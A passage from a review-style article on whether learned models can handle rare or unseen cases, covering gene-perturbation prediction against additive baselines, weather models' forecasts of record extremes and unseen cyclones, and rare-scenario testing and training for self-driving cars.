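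These results do not directly contradict the later ones. Roohani and colleagues mainly compared their model with CPA, a no-change model and a model that passes effects along an inferred gene network, rather than with the sum of the single effects. They also scored the interaction between two genes as a whole, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored each read-out gene separately. A model could rank gene pairs fairly well by the strength of their interaction and still be wrong about which genes respond.

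The claim for PerturbNet is stronger, since independent researchers confirmed part of it. PerturbNet predicts a whole population of cells instead of one average profile. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it was clearly the best method at identifying the genes most affected by a change, for both single changes and pairs. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports its developers' earlier test on Norman's data. The table gives the average *R*² for five of the eight methods in that test, which included single changes as well as pairs.

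| Method | All genes | 50 most affected genes |
|---|---|---|
| PerturbNet | 0.928 | 0.535 |
| Biolord | 0.923 | 0.436 |
| Cells taken from the training data | 0.912 | 0.375 |
| GEARS | 0.853 | 0.451 |
| Linear model | 0.830 | 0.489 |

Cells taken from the training data, regardless of their gene changes, scored 0.912 on all genes, because most genes hardly respond to most changes. The linear model ranks last on all genes but second on the most affected ones. PerturbNet scores highest in both columns, but the test did not include the sum of the single effects as a baseline. Yu and colleagues found that PerturbNet predicted strongly synergistic pairs better than pairs with no known interaction, and redundant pairs worse. This finding compares the model's accuracy on different kinds of pairs, so it does not show that the model would beat addition on synergistic ones.

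### Which score is the right one?

Many studies use a score called *Pearson delta*, the correlation between the predicted and measured differences between changed and unchanged cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues argue that it rewards models for predicting effects that all the gene changes share. For example, cells may divide less often whichever gene is changed. Across ten datasets, the models' scores correlated strongly with the size of this shared effect (0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS).

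The score also ignores the overall size of a forecast. One baseline in *Systema*, the "matching mean", predicts the average of the two single-change profiles. Measured from the unchanged cells, that is

$$\frac{y_A+y_B}{2}-y_0 = \tfrac12\bigl[(y_A-y_0)+(y_B-y_0)\bigr]$$

or exactly half the additive prediction. Since halving every change leaves a correlation the same, the two forecasts always get the same Pearson delta.

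On pairs with neither gene seen, the matching mean predicts the average changed cell, and it scored 11% higher than GEARS, the best model. Viñas Torné and colleagues then measured all changes from the average changed cell instead of the unchanged cells. Scores fell sharply, and only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative scores on these pairs. When one or both genes had been seen, the matching mean was still among the three best methods, along with GEARS and scGPT.

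*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that, if only a few genes respond, an unweighted average error over thousands of genes hardly penalises a model that predicts the same profile every time. The paper proposes giving more weight to the genes that respond and measuring each score against a known bad forecast and a known good one. On this scale, predicting the dataset average scores no better than the bad forecast. Training with the weighted error also made models less likely to predict something close to the average. A 2025 preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, concludes that the negative findings are largely due to the scores, not the models.

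This is a good argument against treating the dataset average as a serious baseline. It is weaker against the additive prediction, which differs for every pair and uses real measurements of both genes. A fairer score should give credit for those measurements too.

### Newer models and small gains

Some recent models do slightly better than addition on Norman's data. *OCCAM* (2026) reports a higher Pearson delta for its model than for the sum of single effects on 111 unseen pairs. The lead was 0.013 on the 36 most additive pairs and 0.026 on the 36 least additive ones. The researchers chose both groups from pairs with similar effect sizes, so larger responses alone are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the model had the best average in only six of 12 comparisons when they included simple baselines.

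*scBIG++* (2026) shows that a model can predict one interaction well and still be less accurate overall than adding the effects of the two single-gene changes. Changing the genes PTPN12 and UBASH3B together raised a score for red-blood-cell genes to 0.485. The model predicted 0.466, while addition predicted 0.277. But over all 32 test pairs and 13 groups of genes, the model's average error was 0.0546, compared with 0.0508 for addition.

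When interactions are rare, small errors on the other values can outweigh the gain from predicting the interactions correctly. Suppose addition is wrong by one unit on the 4% of values with interactions and exact on the rest, for an average error of 0.04. A model that predicts every interaction perfectly but is wrong by 0.05 units on the other 96% has an average error of 0.048. Addition therefore scores better on average error, even though the model would be more useful to someone who mainly wants to find synergies.

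### Too few pairs, too much noise, or the wrong models?

The seven models predicted gene levels less accurately than simply adding the effects of the two single changes. A shortage of measured pairs cannot explain this, because addition uses no pairs and the models had the same 100 single changes to learn from. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) suggests that addition does well because the joint response of many pairs is close to the sum of the single effects. The models failed to learn even this simple rule accurately, so the problem is in their design or training.

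The shortage is a more plausible reason for the missed interactions. The 100 genes form 4,950 pairs, and each split had only 62 of them, or 1.3%, for training. If interactions can take any form, those 62 provide no information about the rest. A model has to assume that similar genes interact in similar ways, and it needs a measure of similarity. GEARS gets one from the database of gene functions, but Roohani and colleagues say that it still has to train on some pairs to predict others accurately.

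Simulated data may supply some of the missing information. *Predicting transcriptional interactions with GrnPFN* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated gene networks. The model predicts only how the joint effect differs from the sum of the two single effects, so it does not have to relearn addition. It improved predictions at the start of an experiment, when researchers have measured few pairs, but the gains depend on how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones.

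The kind of data matters as well as the amount. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested predictions for single genes that were new to the models, only a linear model trained on gene changes from another experiment consistently beat the other methods. Pretraining on large collections of general cell data helped only a little. Recording millions more cells without changing their genes may improve these predictions less than testing a few thousand new gene changes.

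Noise also affects the additive forecast, which combines three measured averages, so it is unlikely to explain why addition is more accurate. But noise does make interactions harder to learn and to score, because a small departure from addition can look like random variation. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also kept gene changes that may not have worked as intended. If a change worked in the single-gene experiment but failed in the pair, the smaller joint effect would look like buffering.

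## Can weather models forecast extremes they have not seen?

Weather forecasting involves far more factors than the gene experiments. FourCastNet, a weather model trained on past data, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables at about a million points around the globe, or some 20 million numbers. Its training data contain one state every six hours from 1979 to 2015, about 54,000 in total. Every forecast therefore starts from a combination of values that never occurred in training. Learned models still forecast ordinary weather well, often better than physics simulations, so new combinations alone do not prevent good forecasts. Extreme weather is harder to forecast because the training data may contain nothing similar.

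### How a learned model makes a forecast

A learned model takes the state of the atmosphere *x* at time *t* and calculates the state a short time later:

$$x(t+\Delta t) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

Here *M* is a neural network and θ stands for its weights. In FourCastNet, the step Δ*t* is six hours and each output becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Training adjusts the weights until the calculated states are close to the recorded ones.

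A physics simulation also moves forward in steps, but it calculates each step from equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that these equations do not change when conditions pass a historical record. A simulation can still go wrong in new conditions, because it only approximates clouds and other small-scale processes. A learned model relies only on past states, and the relationships it found in them may not hold beyond their range.

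*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models still need physics models. Most train on ERA5, a global record that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining past observations with a physics model. They also usually take their starting states from physics-based systems.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

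A "gray swan" is an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. They measured a storm's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

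One version of the training data left out every global state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including almost all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. A control version left out the same number of states at random but kept all the strong cyclones. Two more versions left out strong cyclones only over the Western Pacific or only over the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each version and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

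| Strong tropical cyclones in training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All of them (full data and control) | Followed the drop in pressure fairly well, but made the storms somewhat too weak |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the ocean basin of the test storm | All storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. Networks trained on strong cyclones predicted this strengthening about a day later than it happened, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks without such training, Lee weakened at first, and its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When these networks started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken towards the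 range of intensities in that data.

These networks' training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa, so only the combination of such low pressure and a tropical location was missing. But storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. Wind also depends on pressure differently in the two kinds of storm.

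For networks that had seen strong cyclones only in other basins, a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific was also a missing combination. These networks did much better because cyclones work in much the same way across basins. Kong and colleagues' theorem similarly requires a module to work the same way in its new context. The networks matched those with full training on three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, and the remaining gap may simply reflect fewer strong storms in training.

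A possible explanation for the failure is that the networks had not learned the physics of a cyclone. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

*Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the storm's centre, *V* the wind speed around the centre, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *f* the strength of the Coriolis effect. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the fully trained networks broke this balance about as badly as those from the networks trained without strong cyclones. Building the equation into training might therefore not help with unseen storms.

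This is the strongest evidence on extrapolation in weather models because the researchers controlled what the networks had seen, but it covers only one fairly old model and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in the same way, but did not retrain any of them. They also found that all versions had similar errors on global weather, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

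### A new intensity or a new place?

On 16 April 2024, a storm brought up to 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours to the United Arab Emirates. Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that the storm's rainfall was twice the highest for the region in the training data. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast it up to eight days ahead.

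The researchers attribute this success to *translocation*. The models had been trained on storms with similar dynamics in other parts of the world and could apply what they had learned to Dubai. Extrapolation would mean forecasting a strong storm after training only on weaker ones, which FourCastNet failed to do. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) concludes that an event without precedent at one location may resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data.

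Training on similar storms from elsewhere does not guarantee a good forecast. A third model, FuXi, predicted too little rain for Dubai, although it was trained on nearly the same historical record as GraphCast.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested far more events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record whenever a value at a grid point was more extreme than any ERA5 value there for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many of these belong to the same weather events, because neighbouring points often break records together.

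Across all of 2020's weather, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than ECMWF's physics model HRES at most lead times, while a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, did not. But HRES beat all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind records.

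Two later studies dispute that this pattern demonstrates a failure to extrapolate. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes, as it did for the gene models. Suppose the record is 40°C and today's conditions lead to 38°C in nine cases out of ten and 42°C in the tenth. The forecast that minimises squared error is 38.4°C, which is below the record and 3.6 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 42°C. If it reached 43°C, the same forecast would be 4.6 degrees too low, so the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is the best possible by this measure. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median. The median here is 38°C, so their forecasts would be even further below the temperature on record days.

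This explains why learned models underestimate records but not why HRES did better. A simulation that produced 38°C or 42°C at random, with the right odds, would also average 38.4°C on the record days. Part of the difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models' errors against ERA5 but HRES's errors against its own starting states. Those states had slightly less intense heat and cold on the days when ERA5 showed a record, which gave HRES a somewhat easier target. But HRES also did better than versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when the researchers measured all of them against the same reference.

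Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three learned models beat HRES when every model was scored against ERA5, but HRES beat them when the reference was its own starting states. On wind records, HRES had the smaller error with either reference. The evidence that the learned models have a weakness is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

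Newer learned models produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The table shows the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, over lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the improvement in the Brier score at three days. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 or 0).

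| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast (%) | Improvement in Brier score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45 | baseline |
| Physics with a statistical correction | 9–16 | 14 |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 11–21 | 21 |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 9–17 | 24 |

For record temperatures, the averages of the learned ensembles had typical errors of 1.4 to 2.9°C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics ensemble. Statistically correcting the physics ensemble brought a similar improvement, so a large part of its problem was that its forecasts were too close together. The corrected ensemble predicted records too often, which partly explains its smaller gain in the Brier score.

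These results also depend on which reference data the forecasts are scored against. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the HRES starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The learned models had a clear lead when scored against the HRES states but no consistent lead against ERA5. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

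Some of these records may not have been new to the models, because Wessel and colleagues defined them relative to the years up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore defined records relative to the years up to 2021 in their study of four learned ensembles. Evaluated against ERA5, all four had better tail scores than the physics ensemble for heat and cold, and their lead for heat grew at thresholds further beyond the record. Results for wind were mixed.

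Most of the gain for extreme heat came from fewer false alarms. Only 28 heat cases exceeded the highest threshold, set two standard deviations of the yearly maxima above the old record. In two-day forecasts, WeatherNext 2's tail score was 61% better than the physics ensemble's over all days, but its forecasts for those 28 cases were 18% worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast an intensity it has not seen. Neither study removed extremes from the training data, and Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now also testing ensembles.

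### Where a cyclone goes and how strong it gets

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 53 of them from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability density map and scored it by the density at the storm's actual position. For 41 of the 2025 storms, every ensemble had enough forecasts with a recognisable cyclone to allow a comparison. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics ensemble on about 90% of these. The average difference in log density was 0.93, so FGN typically gave the true position about 2.5 times the density (e^0.93).

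FGN and GenCast, another learned model, however, made peak winds too weak, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Sun and colleagues' study suggests that location is easier to forecast because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and these winds are not rare even when the cyclone is. FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms almost as well when trained without strong cyclones as when trained with them. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports, however, that Pangu-Weather beat physics models on cyclone tracks overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

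The weak winds do not prove a failure to extrapolate either, because the models may have reproduced an error in their training data. ERA5 itself underestimates peak winds in cyclones, and FGN and GenCast predicted intensities close to ERA5's. The models did capture the relationship between wind and pressure, the two measures of strength. The rank correlation between them was −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the reference.

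The benchmark includes storms of every hurricane category, most of them no stronger than storms in the training data. It also starts from storms known to have formed, so it does not measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never appears.

Forecasters can combine machine learning models with physics models. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather to supply a regional physics model with the large-scale weather around its region. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead.

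### Generating extremes nobody has recorded

If models cannot extrapolate to stronger storms, developers could add artificial ones to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and use gradient descent to find small changes in the initial weather that lead to a chosen outcome. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but with small changes to its starting state, the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. This method can find a storm that is possible in the weather model, but not how likely it is. The storm may also be unrealistic if the model is unreliable at that intensity.

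*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested a storm generator, StormGen, on real extremes. The researchers withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each from its initial rainfall and a general setting for extreme storms, and many versions reached the withheld range. This result is more encouraging than FourCastNet's, but the tasks differ. StormGen had to produce plausible rainfall from a starting point that already belonged to an extreme storm, and some withheld storms may have combined a familiar duration with a familiar intensity.

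*Rare-event sampling* can also estimate probabilities. Suppose an extreme occurs in one simulation out of 1,000, so ten examples would take about 10,000 runs. Researchers can instead run 100 simulations for a third of the period, keep the ten that have moved furthest towards the extreme, and make ten slightly altered copies of each. They run these copies for the next third and repeat the process. If one in ten simulations passes each of the three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The three stages together yield about ten examples and take as much computing time as 100 full runs.

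The method depends on a good guess about which simulations are heading towards the extreme. A learned model can make this guess with little computation, while the physics model still simulates the weather. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs a learned emulator with a climate model this way. Engineers use related methods to speed up the testing of self-driving cars. Early signs of progress make the search fast, as the clicks do in Simon's defective safe, so an extreme that develops without such signs still takes a lot of computation to find.

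Sun and colleagues think extremes simulated by a physics model are more promising as training data than storms from a generative model, because training models repeatedly on their own output can degrade them. But researchers still have to decide which kinds of extreme to look for and fit each artificial storm into a realistic global state. The physics model's errors would also enter the training data.

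## How do self-driving cars cope with rare situations?

Companies that build self-driving cars can gather more data by driving further, but nearly all the extra miles are uneventful. Average drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). A self-driving car has to handle the situations that lead to those crashes, but the better it gets at avoiding them, the fewer examples its own driving provides.

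### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) why more driving data may help so little. In gradient descent, each example pushes a network's weights up or down, and a training step follows the average push. Ordinary scenes contain almost no information about avoiding a crash, but they still add noise to that average.

Suppose a weight needs to increase. One example in a million is safety-critical and pushes the weight up by 1, while every other example pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The average push is one millionth, but the variance of a single push is almost exactly 1. An average over *n* examples has noise of about 1/√*n*, so it takes 10^12 examples for the noise to shrink to the size of the average push. If developers could set the push of every ordinary example to zero, the average would stay the same and the variance would fall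 to one millionth. A million examples would then be enough, and only about one of them would be safety-critical.

In general, let *Y* be the push from an example, μ its average and ρ the share of safety-critical examples. With *I* equal to 1 for safety-critical examples and 0 for the rest,

$$\text{Var}(Y I) = \rho\,E[Y^2] - \mu^2 \;\leq\; \rho\,\bigl(E[Y^2]-\mu^2\bigr) = \rho\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

Training on all the examples therefore gives a variance at least 1/ρ times as large as training on only the safety-critical examples. Liu and Feng define the rarity *r* as −log₁₀ρ, so this factor is 10^*r*.

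The proof assumes that the pushes from ordinary examples cancel out, and that their squares are as large on average as those from safety-critical examples. Liu and Feng argue that the second assumption roughly holds early in training, when the weights are still random. It should hold less well later, because a network that has mastered ordinary scenes makes smaller errors on them. But some noise will remain, because one driver would brake where another would change lanes, and the network may have no way to predict which choice a recording contains.

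Training only on safety-critical scenes would avoid much of the problem, but developers have to identify those scenes first. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng warn that the data must include near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show which responses worked.

### How many miles show that a car is safe?

Rarity also makes it hard to test a finished car. Suppose that a car fails with probability *p* in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of no failure in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3. After *n* miles without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

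$$p < \frac{3}{n}$$

Human driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles, the figure that Liu and Feng use. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the company would need about 470 million miles.

The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same. A software update may change it, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero after every update. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would have to keep its software unchanged for 60 weeks to reach 300 million miles. In practice, developers assume that an update leaves most of the car's behaviour unchanged, and they still count the earlier miles as evidence. That assumption may be reasonable for a small update, but miles driven before the update cannot confirm it. Moving to a new city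 or onto faster roads causes the same problem, because the mix of situations changes.

### Tests with trained bad drivers

Feng and colleagues reduced the number of tests by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous and then correcting for the added danger, a method called *importance sampling*.

Suppose that another driver cuts in dangerously close in one test drive out of 10,000, and that the car crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 per million drives. If simulated drivers cut in once every ten drives instead, 10,000 drives will contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Because the cut-ins are 1,000 times too frequent, each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. That gives 0.02 crashes in 10,000 drives, which matches the true rate of 2 per million.

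If *x* describes everything the other vehicles do during a drive, *P*(*x*) is its probability in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the dangerous traffic, the estimate from *n* drives is

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if drive *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The vehicles make many decisions in one drive, so the ratio is a product over all of them. The dangerous traffic must also be able to produce every kind of crash that normal traffic can.

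Choosing *q* is hard because a bad choice gives a few crashes enormous weights and makes the estimate unstable. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network that decides which vehicle should make a dangerous move, and when. To get around the curse of rarity, they deleted the moments without danger from the training data. They showed the benefit on a simpler problem, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. There, they deleted 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause more crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

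In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, normal traffic produced about one crash in 6.3 million drives. Estimating that rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million drives. With the trained traffic, an average of 91,000 drives was enough, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

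A speedup this large would let a developer repeat the whole evaluation after each software update. The same simulated traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining, and the evaluation was again about 1,000 times faster than in normal traffic.

But the weights recover only the crash rate in simulated normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, and running more tests will not reveal the error. The tests also miss any situation that the simulator cannot produce. Feng and colleagues mainly covered the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They suggest later adding factors such as weather, each of which would require large amounts of real-world data.

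### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a dataset of rare scenes from real roads. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe 4,021 of them, each 20 seconds long. To find such scenes, they searched driving records with fixed rules and a language model. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, this search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those miles, leaving 0.03% of the original. Waymo's preview of the dataset, *End-to-End Driving*, includes a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 miles per hour.

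A planner receives the camera images, the car's recent movements and an instruction such as "go left", and must plan the next five seconds. Since a driver can often respond to a scene in several reasonable ways, human raters gave scores from 0 to 10 to three possible paths for each scene. A plan earns the score *s* of a rated path if it stays close enough to it, and otherwise earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

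where *d* is the plan's deviation divided by the allowed deviation. At speeds above 11 metres per second, for example, the plan may be 1 metre to the side of the rated path after three seconds. A plan that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10 earns 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The best of the three results counts, averaged over two moments, and no plan scores below 4.

The table shows five systems from 2025.

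| Planner | Type | Other driving datasets used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Language model | Two | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | Three | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Language model | None | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | One | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Language model | One | 7.986 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that additional datasets clearly help planners built on language models but hardly help diffusion models. They suggest that written reasoning lets a language model apply knowledge from scenes that look different. The final scores only weakly support this, because AutoVLA used two additional datasets and scored worse than HMVLM, which used none. The systems were also trained differently. For instance, Poutine used the benchmark's own score as its reward in reinforcement learning, while AutoVLA used the distance from the recorded path.

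Progress since then has been slow. In May, *DriveMA* (2026) reported a score of 8.079 for its larger model. Its smaller model scored 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on a group of especially difficult scenes that Waymo selected by hand. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135, the highest published score in its comparison.

Seo and Joa used a driving model that writes down its reasoning before it plans a path. Because this reasoning is often wrong, they trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning affects the plan. They tested the model in a simulator, where a drive passed if the car caused no collision and stayed on the road. Out of 300 drives for each setup, 243 passed with the reasoning removed, 252 with the reasoning at its normal strength and 262 with the controller. They ran each scene only once, so chance may account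 for part of these differences.

Waymo's benchmark scores a plan without carrying it out, so small errors cannot build up as they would on the road. It also tests mostly rare combinations rather than unseen ones. The training and test scenes come from the same search, although some cities appear only in the test.

### Can developers list the long tail?

Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that collecting more data is too slow a way to remove rare errors. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from the observation that a network's error tends to fall as a small power of the amount of data *N*:

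$$\text{error} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

The error falls in proportion to N^−α, where N is the amount of training data and α is estimated to be 0.1 or less. With α = 0.1, reducing the error from 10^−2 to 10^−6, a factor of 10^4, requires (10^4)^10 = 10^40 times as much data.

This figure depends heavily on α. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive α = (β − 1)/2β for a long tail in which the *i*-th most common situation has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β). They choose β = 1.25, which gives α = 0.1. With β = 2, α would be 0.25 and the factor would be 10^16, which is 10^24 times smaller but still out of reach. The calculation also extends a trend far beyond the measured range. It supports the claim that scaling is slow better than it supports any particular number.

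Their other objection is to the use of average error as the goal of training, because it can hide rare failures, like the errors on snowy nights in the PAC example. A car that fails every time it meets a motorcyclist lying in the road and facing traffic could even pass the 300-million-mile test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would instead train the car on the kind of scenario where it currently does worst:

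$$\min_\theta\;\max_{s}\;E_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\bigr]$$

Here *s* is a scenario described in words, *G*(*s*) produces many variations of it, and ℓ is the error of the network *f* with weights θ. Averaging within a scenario keeps a single mislabelled image from dominating training.

Mobileye's Meteor tool uses a vision-language model to examine a failure and propose a cause, such as difficulty recognising pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches the company's recordings for similar scenes and checks whether the network fails on those too. If it does, the scenes go into training, along with generated video when there are too few real examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail of rare situations is huge but "enumerable". They are making the case for their own company's tool, and their article gives no measurements of how much Meteor improves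 a car's driving.

Kannan (2026), an executive at Motional, another developer of self-driving cars, disagrees about the list. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, he writes that nobody can plan for every rare case because "there are just far too many". He thinks a car must be able to reason about situations it has never encountered. Motional has therefore started to release 20,000 clips of rare scenes, with 247,000 annotations that explain what matters in each scene and why a given action is right. Kannan is also promoting his company's product, and he reports no driving results either.

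Neither company argues for relying on scale alone. The usual argument for doing so is the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat hand-designed ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that scale is necessary but not sufficient.

Whether a list can work depends on how many factors combine to cause a failure. "Fallen motorcyclist facing traffic" is a two-way or three-way combination, so one entry covers many states. The ten-factor system described earlier has 15,000 three-way combinations, which an automated tool could work through, but about 3.3 million six-way ones. Mobileye's plan is therefore realistic if driving failures involve as few factors as most software failures do. If they often involve many, Kannan is right that the list would never be complete. Answering Kuhn's open question about the failures of autonomous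 systems would settle the dispute.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark and others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

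The cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the software treats them as four-way stops, but a car occasionally asks for confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the outage. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of failed lights.

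These reports suggest that the cars could handle failed traffic lights one at a time but not so many at once. A request for confirmation delays one car when a single light fails, but when lights fail across much of a city, many cars may make the request at the same time. Each stopped car then holds up others in already heavy traffic. A developer would not have found this problem by repeatedly testing one car at one failed light.

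Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross the affected intersections more decisively. The update adds a factor to the cars' input: whether a light has failed alone or as part of a wider outage.

Another pair of familiar elements, freeways and construction sites, caused trouble in May 2026. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle such sites. According to the Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal records contained no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Liu and Feng recommend avoiding difficult situations as one remedy for the curse of rarity, but the safety record then contains no evidence about those situations.

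### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

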